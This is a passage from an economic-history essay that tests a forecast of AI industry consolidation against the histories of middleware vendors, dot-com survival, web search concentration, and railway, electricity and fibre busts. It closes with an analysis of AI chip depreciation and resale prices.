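Object Design did much worse. It sold ObjectStore, a database for storing software objects directly, and in 2000 it renamed itself eXcelon after a newer XML product. Sales of the new product grew only modestly while ObjectStore's revenue fell steeply, and in 2002 the company nearly lost its stock-market listing. That October, Progress Software agreed to buy it for about $24 million, according to Rossi (2002), *Progress buys troubled Excelon in $24 million deal*. In 2013 Progress sold ObjectStore to companies belonging to ESW Capital,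 an investor in mature business software, according to Wikipedia's *Object Design, Incorporated*. Ignite Technologies (2015), another ESW company, then announced that it had acquired the rights. The product is still sold, under the name "ObjectStore AI". Cusick calls this kind of relabelling "AI washing" and recalls that vendors in the 1990s presented older tools as object-oriented.

IBM is the only one of the four outside vendors Cusick names that remains independent. Its later competitor JBoss, a free Java application server, became part of Red Hat, which IBM now owns. In *Evolving our middleware strategy* (2025), Red Hat announced that the JBoss teams would move to IBM and share a product strategy with WebSphere, IBM's own application server. Mesnil, a JBoss engineer, confirmed his own move that September in a blog post, *Working @ IBM* (2025).

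### Market shares

Cusick gives no market shares, but research firms published them throughout the period. The table shows the largest suppliers by revenue. The estimates for 2000 and 2001 come from Newman's *Gartner Report Names Top-Five App Server Vendors*, ClickZ and CRN's *Giga*. Those for 2002 and 2003 come from InformationWeek's *IBM Takes Lead In App Servers* and Taft's *Analysts* (2004). The last two come from Boulton's *SOA, Virtualization Jolt App Server Market* (2006) and Oracle (2013).

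| Year | Research firm | Market covered | Largest shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Gartner, 2001 estimate | New application-server licences | BEA 41%, IBM 31%, iPlanet 13% |
| 2000 | Gartner, 2002 estimate | New application-server licences | BEA 33%, IBM 22%, Sun 10% |
| 2001 | Gartner | New application-server licences | BEA 34%, IBM 31%, Sun 9% |
| 2001 | Giga | Java application servers | BEA 34%, IBM 34%, Sun 7% |
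| 2002 | Gartner | Java application servers | IBM 37%, BEA 29% |
| 2003 | IDC | Java application servers | IBM 29%, BEA 26%, Oracle 19% |
| 2005 | IDC | Newer application servers, including Microsoft's | BEA 24%, Microsoft 15%, IBM 13%, Oracle 10% |
| 2012 | Gartner | Application servers | Oracle 41%, next vendor below 32% |

These numbers are rough. Gartner's two estimates of BEA's share in 2000 differ by eight percentage points. John Rymer, an analyst at Giga, told InformationWeek's sister publication that such figures were "opaque", because IBM sold more than 300 products under the WebSphere name and several companies gave their application servers away with other products. The size of the market was also uncertain. For 2003, IDC's figures for IBM's revenue and share imply a market of nearly $2.2 billion, while *IBM continues gains in server software* (2004) quotes a Gartner estimate of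 $1 billion for commercial Java application servers.

No estimate gives any vendor more than half the application-server market. BEA and IBM led together for several years, and Oracle and IBM led after Oracle bought BEA. The market therefore passes the absolute test for having no dominant winner. But the estimates don't show that it became less winner-take-all, because the leader's share was about as large in 2012 as in Gartner's first estimate for 2000.

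IBM, however, dominated two neighbouring markets. In 2002 it had 80.8% of the market for message-oriented middleware, which holds messages between programs until the recipient is ready. In 2005 it had 68% of the market for older application servers, such as those that process transactions on mainframes. A researcher who used either market as the historical guide to AI would have predicted a dominant winner.

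A market with two strong suppliers can also be expensive for customers. Soon after buying BEA, Oracle raised the price of WebLogic by 47%, from $17,000 to $25,000 per processor, while most of its other prices rose by about 15%. Johnson (2008), in *Pumping it dry*, attributed this to a "two-horse race" between Oracle and IBM. Johnson, whose company sold a competing product, expected customers to leave. Oracle evidently expected many to stay, even though competitors' servers supported the same Java standard. Klemperer's "fat-cat" effect would explain the price rise.

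Revenue shares also leave out free software, so they overstate the leaders' shares of use. JBoss had a huge number of users but little revenue (IT Jungle, 2009). Gartner attributed part of the 8% fall in spending on commercial Java application servers in 2003 to free alternatives.

### Was there a consolidation?

The number of suppliers in Cusick's sample fell only from four to three. IBM, Sun, BEA and Object Design were separate companies at the time of the seminar, and their products now belong to IBM, Oracle and ESW Capital. Oracle already sold an application server, so its purchases of BEA and Sun each removed a competitor, while Object Design's ObjectStore mostly just changed owners.

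The middleware market as a whole provides better evidence. Application servers were one of the 12 segments into which Gartner divided it. Gartner called 2008 a year of "major shakeout" after several big acquisitions. The five largest vendors' share of middleware revenue rose from 52% in 2008 to about 58% in 2009, while total revenue grew from $15.5 billion to $15.9 billion. Zawya's *Gartner says worldwide application infrastructure and middleware market revenue increased* reproduces a later Gartner table in which the top five had 61% in 2010. Large vendors were buying smaller ones in a growing market, as Cusick would expect.

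The CORBA market, by contrast, consolidated without a shakeout. Several vendors dropped or played down their CORBA products before technology shares crashed, and more did so afterwards. Henning describes a booming market that became a fringe one, with far fewer vendors and customers.

Gartner made a much more precise forecast than Cusick's. In *Application Server Vendors*, Natis and Pezzini (October 2001) reviewed 16 vendors and gave a probability of 0.7 that three or four of them would have more than 90% of application-server revenue by 2006. In IDC's figures for 2005, the top four had about 63% of the market for newer application servers. IDC may have defined the market slightly differently, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 27 points. A single miss doesn't discredit a forecast made at 70%, but these two specialists overestimated how quickly the market would concentrate.

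The number of vendors didn't clearly fall either. Gartner's 2008 review covered 32 products from 29 vendors, according to Microsoft, which was among the leaders. The 2001 review had left out several smaller vendors that Gartner tracked, so the two counts may not be comparable. They do show that a market can keep many small suppliers for years while a few large ones take most of the money. If AI tools develop in the same way, a count of vendors could show no consolidation even when most customers have only a few realistic choices.

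### Common standards, but not CORBA

The claim about standards fits this period better. By 2001 nearly every vendor of modern application servers except Microsoft supported J2EE, a standard Sun had developed, so programmers could learn one set of interfaces and use it with many companies' products. HTTP, which had existed before the Object Web's vendors began to compete, became the common standard for calls between different companies' programs.

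HTTP standardises less than CORBA tried to. It specifies how a request travels, but each company that offers a REST interface still chooses its own operations and names its own data. A developer who has connected a shop to Amazon's services has to write different code to connect it to eBay's. REST alone would therefore fail the test proposed for AI tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic started, is an attempt to solve a similar problem between AI applications and outside tools.

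Most of the industry belonged to the OMG, which published detailed specifications, but developers chose simpler methods that they could use immediately over existing web connections. Someone in 1999 could reasonably have predicted that the industry would settle on common standards, but it was much harder to predict which ones, and the keynote speaker, an expert on objects, chose the wrong ones.

### Vendors missing from the sample

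Cusick is surprised that nearly all the companies at the seminar continue "in one form or another", but a large company's seminar is likely to attract already well-established vendors. Other application-server vendors did not last. Hewlett-Packard (HP) paid about $470 million for Bluestone Software in early 2001 and discontinued its application server the following year. IT World Canada's *HP eliminates several middleware products* reported that HP would rely on partners such as Microsoft and BEA instead. ITWeb reported that Progress bought Persistence, another of the 16 vendors in Gartner's 2001 review, for $16 million.

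Cusick's paper contains a second sample that supports the opposite conclusion. In the 1990s AT&T's standard list of software development tools included six for AI: C5, CLASSIC, MLT, PLISP, OD and R++. Cusick says that most AI tools of that time, including these six, have not survived to today's market, though he argues that the work laid foundations for later AI. Little documentation of the six remains, and part of his evidence that they existed is a company coffee mug with many of their names on it. A list of old AI tools is at least as relevant as a list of old middleware vendors to whether today's AI tools will still be around in 25 years, and it suggests that most will not be.

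### Old ideas under new names

Cusick argues that the Object Web is now everywhere under other names, so it did not fail. His main example is microservices, small separate programs that together make up an application and call one another over a network. Each one keeps its data and inner workings to itself and offers the others a defined interface, much as an object does. Kubernetes, a widely used system, manages these programs across many machines. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, also described the web as a collection of objects.

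Some modern tools resemble CORBA very closely. With Google's gRPC, as with CORBA, developers write a language-neutral interface definition and a compiler produces stubs from it. Other examples are weaker. Cusick includes Amazon's S3 storage service because it stores "objects", but these are essentially files with labels attached and, unlike CORBA objects, they have no operations of their own.

Modern designs have also dropped one of CORBA's central ideas, which was to make a call to another machine look the same as a call inside one program. A network call is far slower and can fail halfway, in which case the calling program may be unable to determine whether the other program has done the work. Programmers who use microservices therefore usually set time limits on calls and decide in advance what should happen when no reply comes.

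Cusick extends the comparison to AI agents, which he sees as objects on the web with some added autonomy. That fits the way agents call outside tools, but the autonomy matters for standards. In CORBA, a programmer decided in advance which operation to call, and a compiler could check that the call matched the interface. An agent built on a language model often chooses a tool based on a description in ordinary language. Two suppliers can follow the same protocol and still get different results, because their models respond differently to the same description.

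## The dot-com companies after the crash of 2000

While the Object Web's vendors were selling software to businesses, thousands of new companies were trying to sell goods, advertising and services to the public over the web. Everyone already used the same web protocols when the boom began, so the history of these "dot-com" companies, unlike that of middleware, shows what happens to competition once an industry has the shared standards that Cusick expects for AI.

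### Get big fast

*Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?* (Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller, 2006) traces much of the boom's spending to a strategy called "get big fast". A company that followed it spent heavily on advertising, staff and computers to win customers before its rivals, and put off making a profit. Supposedly, the first company in a category would gain so much from its size that later entrants could never catch up, and it would then earn enough to repay its early losses. On this reasoning, investors had little reason to back companies that trailed the leaders. In November 1999 a venture capitalist told Business Week that first place was great and second pretty good, but "number three is why bother".

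The economics behind this was sound for markets with strong enough network effects, where Klemperer's account predicts a single winner. But someone who buys dog food online gains nothing when other people do the same. Goldfarb and colleagues think businesspeople applied the theory far too widely, encouraged by a business press that was much keener on "first-mover advantage" than academics were. *From Investor Fantasy to Regulatory Nightmare*, a law article, likewise blames a misunderstanding of network economics for investors' preference for technology shares over any other kind.

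Goldfarb and colleagues built a mathematical model of how the belief could spread among venture capitalists, who invest other people's money in start-ups. Each investor gets a private, unreliable hint about whether a start-up deserves a large investment, a small one or none. Each can also see what the others have invested in, but not yet whether it paid off. After several large investments in a row (five in the model's worked example), the next investor reasonably trusts the pattern more than their own hint and invests heavily too. Everyone who follows does the same whatever their own hint, so their decisions add no information. One visible failure can break the belief even when everyone seems to share it.

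The model also explains why money left the whole sector instead of moving to more modest start-ups. The people supplying the money learn of failures later than the venture capitalists do, and can't tell an overambitious start-up from a sensible one. They also know that venture capitalists share in the profits but not in the losses. After enough failures they stop investing, even though the venture capitalists have by then begun to choose better start-ups. In reality, the suppliers who knew least were members of the public buying shares, and Goldfarb and colleagues concede that fitting them into the model takes "particularly heroic assumptions".

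### The crash

The Nasdaq, a share index made up largely of technology companies, peaked at 5,132 on 10 March 2000. That was about five times its level in August 1995, when the browser maker Netscape first sold shares to the public. By 23 September 2002 the index had fallen 77%, to 1,185. Goldfarb and colleagues put the loss in market value at $4.4 trillion. In *Why the AI boom is different to the dot-com boom*, a New York Times article of December 2025, David Streitfeld puts it at more than $5 trillion and adds that American unemployment rose from 4% to 6%. Dot-com companies failed, and so did telecommunications companies such as WorldCom.

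According to Fortune (2025), rising interest rates were the first blow. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, raised its main rate from about 4.7% in early 1999 to 6.5% in May 2000, which made speculative investments less attractive. Goldfarb and colleagues emphasise the Christmas season of 1999. A year earlier, journalists and investors had judged online shops by sales and customer numbers, and the shops had done well. In 1999 sales doubled or trebled again, but few of the shops made a profit, and inexperience was no longer a good excuse. Agreements that had stopped insiders from selling their shares were also expiring, so the people who knew the businesses best could sell.

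New money then almost disappeared. Commitments to internet venture funds fell from $15.1 billion in the last quarter of 1999 to $283 million in the third quarter of 2001. The number of internet companies going public dropped from 44 in the third quarter of 1999 to none in the last quarter of 2000.

### How many companies survived

Goldfarb and colleagues tested the common belief that the crash killed nearly all the dot-coms, for which the pet shop Pets.com and the grocer Webvan are the standard examples. To avoid choosing companies for their success or fame, they started with 1,142 requests for funding that a single American venture capital fund received between 1998 and 2002. Of these, 1,003 came from businesses that planned to earn money from the internet. They removed 205 that never had a website with something for sale and ten with incomplete records, which left 788 companies. They then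 used archived websites, news databases and web searches to find out whether each company's service still existed in 2004, under either the original owner or a buyer.

Goldfarb and colleagues found that 48% of the dot-coms had survived. Because the companies were of different ages, the researchers also estimated how many survived to a given age by multiplying the survival rates for each year. For example, if 90% of companies survive their first year and 80% of those survive their second, 72% survive both. By this method, about 53% of dot-coms lasted five years.

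The dot-coms closed at an ordinary rate for a young industry. From 2000 to 2004, an average of about 14% closed each year. Car makers closed at a rate of 15% a year between 1900 and 1909, and 21% during their shakeout in 1910 and 1911. For tyre makers, the rate was 10% a year before their shakeout and 30% in 1921. Only penicillin makers, at about 6%, did clearly better than the dot-coms.

Raising money made no measurable difference to a company's chances of survival. Among the 138 companies that had raised at least $3 million, exactly half had closed by 2004. Their investors did much worse. Goldfarb and colleagues estimate, on generous assumptions, that the 86 investments that had ended in a closure, a sale or a stock-market listing returned −44.5% a year. The other 52 companies were still private. Even if all of them had later sold for as much as the successful ones, the overall return would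 have been 11.1%, which is poor for venture capital.

The study can be reconciled with the popular memory of the crash because a company can stay in business after its shareholders have lost nearly everything. The famous failures were also unusually large, whereas 59% of the companies in the sample reported no outside investment.

Goldfarb and colleagues go further and argue that too few companies entered these markets, because founders avoided any category that already had a well-funded leader. Their example is Webvan, which spent about $1 billion on one way of delivering groceries in many cities at once, when several small companies could have tried different ways in different places. strategy+business' *Lessons of the Last Bubble* contrasts Webvan with FreshDirect, which worked on its supply chain in New York before trying to expand. The argument is plausible, but the high survival rate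 is the only statistical evidence for it, and Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to identify companies that could have been founded but weren't.

The study only partly supports the claim about fewer vendors. Its survivors include 57 companies that other companies had bought. Without those, about 40% were still independent in 2004. The study also follows one group of entrants and leaves out companies founded later, so it cannot show whether the total number of suppliers fell. It does show that share prices are a poor guide to how many suppliers are closing, which is relevant to the fall in AI shares in autumn 2026.

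### Web search: from four leaders to one

A high survival rate doesn't prevent one company from taking most of the customers. In the mid-1990s people searched the web with AltaVista, Lycos and several other engines. Google, founded in 1998, entered late, and nearly three years after the crash it still had no clear lead. In January 2003 Yahoo had 26% of American searches, Google 23%, AOL 20% and Microsoft's MSN 17%, according to figures from the measurement firm comScore in ClickZ's *Google Grabs Globe, U.S. to Yahoo!*. AltaVista and Lycos had already become minor engines. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of market concentration was about 1,900, and the four largest suppliers had fairly equal shares.

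Google had 43.1% of American searches in April 2006, according to Rediff's *Google search still rules the world* (2006). By January 2008 it had 58.4%, compared with 22.9% for Yahoo and 9.8% for Microsoft (Corbin, 2008). It took Google about ten years from its founding to win more than half of American searches. Its worldwide share has stayed between roughly 89% and 93% since 2015, according to Search Engine Journal. A 90% share puts the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, above 8,100.

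In the usage figures that Akimitsu collected for July 2026, no supplier of AI models was above 19%. That market looks even more competitive than search did in 2003, but this history suggests that one supplier could still be dominant five years later.

The result also depends on whether one counts visits to search pages or searches run on a company's technology. Google's technology ran 79% of American searches in January 2004, according to Internet News' *Search Industry Gains Clout*, because Yahoo and others used it behind their own search pages. By the end of the year Yahoo and MSN had launched their own technology, and Google's share was down to 44%, even though Google was rising that year when measured by visits to search pages. The same problem arises for AI, where many applications run on another company's model.

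The reason Google stayed on top is disputed in court. In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that it had an illegal monopoly in search. In September 2025 Mehta barred it from exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome browser or Gemini AI app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors, as the US Justice Department announced. He did not force it to sell Chrome. Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) called these limits modest. Both the Justice Department and Google have appealed. In *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Mulholland (2026), Google's vice-president for regulatory affairs, wrote that people use Google "because they want to, not because they're forced to".

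A better product and paid default placement may both explain Google's success, but in different periods. In 2003 Google had to win users from larger and better-known websites, so a better product probably mattered most. Once it was rich, it could also pay browser and phone makers to make it the default search engine, which left competitors with fewer ways to reach users.

### Web servers and online shops

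The market for web servers, the programs that send out a site's pages, developed differently. In October 1994, about 90% of the webmasters at a conference in Chicago used the free server from NCSA, an American research centre, according to Cybercultural's *1995*. When the research firm Netcraft began its surveys in August 1995, it found the NCSA server on 53% of websites, a figure repeated in its *July 2019 Web Server Survey* (2019).

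Apache began as a set of patches to NCSA's program and then replaced it. It served just over half of all sites by January 1998 (Lewell, *Apache Server Still the King*, 1998) and 65% in Netcraft's *Web Server Survey* (2011). A newer program called nginx took the lead with 27.5% in Netcraft's *April 2019 Web Server Survey* (2019), but its share had fallen to 20.4% by July 2026 (Netcraft, *July 2026 Web Server Survey*, 2026). Cloudflare had 16.2% in June 2026 (Netcraft, *June 2026 Web Server Survey*, 2026), and Apache had 12.0% in March 2026 (Netcraft, *March 2026 Web Server Survey*, 2026).

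These figures are shares of websites, which can change abruptly. OpenResty, a server built on nginx, lost more than a third of its sites in June 2026 and regained most of them in July. Even so, no supplier now has close to half of all sites. NCSA's server and Apache were both free, so their long periods in the lead never earned anyone the profits that Google has made from search.

Amazon has led online retail for many years, but it has not been dominant by the 50% test. The research firm eMarketer estimated Amazon's share of American online sales at 37.7% in 2019, having lowered its estimate after Amazon released new figures (Day and Soper, 2019, *Amazon U.S. Online Market Share Estimate Cut to 37.7% From 47%*). Two years later the share was almost 40%, and eMarketer expected Amazon to sell nearly six times as much as Walmart, its closest competitor (Fortune, 2021). More recently, Marketplace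 Pulse's *Amazon and Shopify Are Now Half of U.S. E-Commerce* put the two companies' combined share at 49.7%. Shopify, which provides software for other companies' online shops, claimed 14%, so Amazon had about 36%.

### Open protocols, concentrated services

All three markets depend on the same open standards, mainly HTTP and HTML, the format of web pages. Anyone can use them to build a search engine, a server or a shop without paying a fee or asking permission. These common standards did not prevent dominance at the layer above them, where one company has about 90% of search.

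This is probably because these standards cover very little of what makes a search engine good. HTTP specifies how an engine fetches pages and receives users' queries. It doesn't cover the index of billions of pages, the method of ranking them or the records of what earlier users clicked on, all of which Google built and keeps to itself. A web server does much less beyond what HTTP specifies, so a site's owner can replace Apache with nginx without visitors noticing. Shared standards seem to weaken a leader most when they cover most of what the customer is buying.

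This means that two parts of Cusick's forecast need not occur together. AI tools could adopt a common interface, as he expects, and one company could still dominate the models or applications that use it. Economists raised the same worry about the internet soon after the crash. In *The Internet*, Noam (2003) wrote that the internet's reputation for openness and competition should be re-examined.

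The history also supports a more favourable view of open protocols, which let Google index the web without a deal with AltaVista or Yahoo and let nginx compete with Apache for the same websites. Early leaders could lose their position quickly. Netscape had 90% of the browser market in 1996, according to the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, who worked there, but within a few years most people were using Microsoft's browser.

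OpenAI has used the same open web to reach, by its own count, 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026. Searchlab's *Search engine market share statistics 2026* (2026) includes that figure alongside those for search engines. No witness at the first Google trial called such chatbots a near-term threat to search engines, but they had become central to the case by the hearing on remedies.

The favourable view is therefore right about entry, but it is less convincing about how long dominance lasts. Google still had 91% of conventional search in October 2026, although that figure excludes questions people put to chatbots. Google's most serious challenger in nearly twenty years is the chatbot, a different kind of product that Google also sells.

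### Who is paying this time

Streitfeld lists several reasons to think that AI will not repeat the dot-com crash. The main one is that companies such as Microsoft, Google and Meta, each worth trillions of dollars, are funding and controlling much of the AI build-out. These companies have large, profitable businesses, whereas dot-coms often had little more than an idea and some engineers. Amazon, for example, can spend billions on data centres without reducing its retail sales. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, made a similar point in October 2025, saying that the AI companies "actually have business models and profits".

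Horowitz told Streitfeld that the internet depends on network effects, while AI is more like a computer, which is useful to its first buyer. In 1996 an online shop could reach only a small part of the population, so many dot-coms had too few potential customers to cover their costs. Horowitz invests in AI, which gives him a reason to be optimistic. But if he is right, AI lacks one of the forces that push a market towards a single winner, which would support Cusick's forecast.

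Others in the industry are less reassured. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August 2025 that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, though he also called it the most important development in a very long time. The Computer History Museum's *Is Today's AI Boom Different?* describes an event at which Jerry Kaplan said that the boom is "different just like last time" and predicted that the bubble would burst. Albergotti (2025), in *Bubble or not, there’s nothing artificial about the AI boom*, considers financial speculation separately from a technology's economic benefits because it reveals little about them.

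Streitfeld's argument is a good reason to doubt that AI's main suppliers will suddenly disappear, but a much weaker reason to expect a competitive market. A company with profits from search or online retail can run an AI product at a loss for longer than an independent competitor can, and can offer it to people who already use its other products. Economic Liberties' *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened*, a campaign group's statement on the Google appeal, makes this argument about Gemini. Mehta evidently saw some risk of this too, because he included the Gemini app in the ban on exclusive contracts.

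The same money could also prevent a single winner, since Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon can each afford to stay in the market for years. That would leave a few very large suppliers, much as IBM and Oracle shared the market for application servers, and newcomers would find it hard to join them. Goldfarb and colleagues argue that founders in the 1990s avoided categories that already seemed to have a winner. Today's founders could avoid AI for the same reason, even if the largest companies haven't really won.

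## Railways, electricity and fibre: what a bust leaves behind

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) notes that the companies paying for the AI boom spend most of their money on data centres and chips. The booms in railways, electricity and telecommunications are therefore closer precedents for the chip and cloud layers than the Object Web is. All three lost investors large sums but left equipment that other people used for decades. If an AI bust left nothing as durable, newcomers would find it harder to challenge the survivors.

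### Three busts and three standards

American railway companies borrowed long before they had much traffic. In *AI Could Be the Railroad of the 21st Century. Brace Yourself* (Thompson, 2025), the historian Richard White says that the companies building lines to the Pacific issued bonds against their track, equipment, land and eventually future profits. They might receive only $75 or $80 for each $100 they promised to repay. According to *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* (Tiarsmith, 2026), Jay Cooke's bank failed in 1873, more than a hundred railways went bankrupt, and a five-year depression followed.

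Track mileage kept growing despite the bust, though more slowly for a while, as the economist Noah Smith points out in an essay reprinted in DeLong's *The AI Bust Scenario That No One Is Talking About*. Smith concludes that the problem was financing railways faster than they could earn money, not building too many. White is harsher about the Pacific lines. Experienced eastern railwaymen had calculated that these lines could never pay for themselves. Both may be right, since Smith is describing the whole network and White its most speculative part.

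By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the railway mileage, according to *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* by the Princeton lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar. That consolidation took about thirty years and further crashes, so the ten-year deadline in Cusick's forecast may be too short for infrastructure. The seven groups averaged less than 10% of the mileage each and none dominated the country, but a farmer with only one railway nearby still had no choice of railway.

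The common standard arrived partway through. Most southern lines had rails five feet apart, while 4 feet 8½ inches was usual elsewhere, so workers at the junctions had to move freight to other cars or lift each car onto different wheels. Over two days in 1886, the southern companies moved one rail three inches inwards on roughly 13,000 miles of track, making the gauge close enough for northern cars to use. The companies had negotiated the change among themselves, and it ended the need to transfer freight or change wheels at the junctions. Many of them belonged to a cartel that set freight rates, so compatible track did not guarantee cheaper freight.

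Electricity followed a similar course. Samuel Insull built a utility empire in the 1920s that collapsed in 1932 and cost investors more than $2 billion (nearly $50 billion in today's money). By the 1940s, regional monopolies, either public or regulated, supplied most Americans. The utilities had largely settled on alternating current at 60 cycles a second, so a motor bought in one city would run in another, but this standard did not give customers a choice of supplier.

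In the 1990s telecommunications companies borrowed money to lay fibre-optic cable, some of it from their equipment suppliers. One supplier, Lucent, offered its customers $8.1 billion in loans and later wrote off $3.5 billion, according to Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips*. Forty-seven of the new local carriers went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003, and WorldCom's bankruptcy in 2002 was the largest up to then. Verizon later absorbed what remained of WorldCom, and Level 3 bought the assets of several bankrupt competitors. The internet's protocols had become the common standard before the bust. Much of the cable is still in use, and cheap capacity helped online shops, streaming and cloud computing grow.

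### Who kept the gains

Kshirsagar finds it striking that the owners in all three industries consolidated but still could not keep most of the wealth their networks created. Railways charged by weight and distance, utilities by the kilowatt-hour and carriers by the month or the gigabyte. A farmer who bought machinery because the railway had opened up the Chicago market did not owe the railway a share of the larger harvest. Factories became far more productive when they replaced a central steam engine and its belts with separate electric motors and rearranged their machines, but utilities did not charge them a higher rate for electricity as a result.

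He gives three reasons. Regulators eventually limited what the owners could charge. The owners also knew little about which customers were doing well, or why. And they could not easily enter their customers' businesses, because running a railway is poor preparation for running a farm.

Rate regulation can explain only part of this. By Kshirsagar's own account, the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 had little effect on railways for nearly two decades, and by then they had been through several busts. Railways had also tried to keep more of the gains for themselves. White describes how western railways bought a competing steamship company so that they could raise their rates. The public's share of the gains depended partly on the technology and partly on laws that came late.

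In Kshirsagar's view, AI companies face none of these limits. No regulator caps the price of a token, the small unit of text by which model providers bill. Providers can see from the pattern of requests which applications are becoming popular. Microsoft and Google already sell office software that competes with their customers' products. A company that builds on someone else's model rents the reasoning as well as the servers, whereas Netflix ran its own code on the servers it rented from Amazon.

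Kshirsagar therefore expects the gains to stay concentrated with or without a bust. If there is no bust, the providers can keep much of what their customers earn. A bust would leave behind chips too old to help newcomers, and only Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta would be able to afford the next generation.

The pricing part of this argument is its weakest. A price per token is much like a price per kilowatt-hour, because customers pay the same for the same amount of use whether their application is brilliant or dull. A provider can take a larger share of the value only if it can raise the price without losing customers, which depends on how much competition it has. Smith imagines AI turning out like the airlines, useful and widely adopted but barely profitable. DeLong thinks this is the most likely outcome, because Google, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Facebook would give away good-enough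 AI rather than let a newcomer take their customers. Users would then keep most of the gains, as they did with railways, but independent model companies might not survive.

### How long an AI chip lasts

The other half of the argument depends on how long a chip stays useful. Accountants spread the cost of equipment over its expected useful life, which they call depreciation. Nvidia's H100, the chip behind much of the boom, cost about $30,000, so its depreciation is about $5,000 a year over six years or $10,000 a year over three.

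In October 2025 Kshirsagar argued that AI chips last one to three years, while their owners assume five or six. If so, reported costs would be about half the true ones, and large companies could sell AI too cheaply while customers were signing long contracts. Michael Burry, an investor who predicted the 2008 housing collapse, estimated that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Fortune, 2025). Amazon had cut its assumption for some servers from six years to five, but CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, was "incredibly comfortable" with six (Advisor Perspectives, 2025).

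Chips do not seem to wear out that fast. Kshirsagar cites an unnamed Google engineer who estimated that they last one to two years under heavy use, or three at most. But Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* cites a study by Meta that found a failure rate of 9% a year. At that rate, without repairs, three-quarters of the chips would still work after three years and 57% after six. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the French supercomputer Jean Zay uses its chips intensively for five to six years and then moves them to lighter work. Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation* reports that Microsoft's cloud kept several older Nvidia models in service for seven to nine years. However, Ornn's business is pricing computing power, and those models ran cooler than today's.

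Obsolescence is a better reason to expect chips to have short lives. A working chip may not be worth running once its successor does several times as much with the same electricity. In *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025), the computer scientist David Bader estimates that a chip is useful for training new models for 18 to 24 months, then for another five years for inference, which means running models already trained.

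In *AI Chip Lifespans*, published by Princeton CITP in December 2025, Kshirsagar disputed the idea that old chips would move down to easier work. He argued that there were too few buyers for so many used chips and that new generations were arriving too quickly. He also cited rental prices. An H100 had once rented for more than $8 an hour but by then cost $2.10, while its predecessor, the A100, cost $1.35. Kshirsagar concluded that renters were paying for little more than running costs.

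Electricity can't have been much of the $2.10 hourly rent. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. If we double that to allow for cooling and the rest of the server, and assume a price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about 14 cents an hour. Staff, buildings and networking cost money too, but $2.10 looks like enough to keep an old chip in service.

### Rents and resale prices in 2026

The evidence from 2026 mostly favours longer chip lives. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* reports that the H100 had kept nearly 80% of its original value after about four years. It also cites the analyst Azeem Azhar, who found that AI computing outside China earned $25 billion in the first quarter, against $21 billion of depreciation. But the depreciation figure depends on the lifetimes in dispute. If the chips last half as long as their owners assume, depreciation is nearer $42 billion,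 which is more than the computing earned.

Reports of resale prices conflict badly. Blockworks mentions another report in which the A100 had also kept most of its value. But *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a technical paper on reusing old chips, found A100s on eBay for $1,900 by March 2026, down 84%, and older V100s for $60, down 99.4%. The eBay prices are for single cards, and the A100 listed is the version with less memory. A running cluster with power and customers may well be worth far more than its parts.

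Owners may not need their equipment to last long if rents are high enough. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimated that a data centre full of new Nvidia racks would pay for itself in about a year at October 2025 on-demand prices. Few owners will do that well, since the estimate assumes that the racks stay rented at those prices.

Towards the end of 2026 the market became harder to interpret. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. But EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that in the week to 28 November, rental prices rose for the H100 and the newer H200 and B200, with the B200 at $9.52 an hour, and fell only for the B300. One week of prices can't settle much, but a lifetime of one to three years now looks too short for chips in a strong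 market. How they would hold up in a bust is unknown, because there hasn't been one since companies began buying them on this scale.

Nvidia has a large plan to finance purchases of its chips, but banks and investors value the chips and the infrastructure around them less highly than Nvidia does, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026). Kshirsagar had already compared Nvidia with Lucent, calculating that Nvidia's investments and commitments in October 2025 came to 67% of a year's revenue, against 24% for Lucent's loans. But most of Nvidia's total was a single $100 billion commitment to invest in OpenAI, which is a different risk from a loan to a struggling phone company.

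### What a newcomer could pick up

A low price makes old chips attractive to newcomers, as it did with fibre, provided that the chips can still earn more than they cost to run. Kshirsagar instead treats the low price as a sign that the chips are useless. *DumpsterCluster* used the $60 cards to run a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Nobody could train a leading model that way, so a bust might help companies that run existing models much more than companies that want to build new ones. DeLong also expects surplus clusters to be useful for analysing large datasets.

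Buying a whole cluster brings other problems. In June 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took on $5 billion of debt under a contract that lets the lenders take over its 200,000-chip cluster near Memphis and rent it out if xAI defaults. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, doubts that the lenders would want to. Equipment at this scale breaks constantly and needs far more maintenance than a fibre cable, and much of the cluster's value lies with the staff who know how to keep it running.

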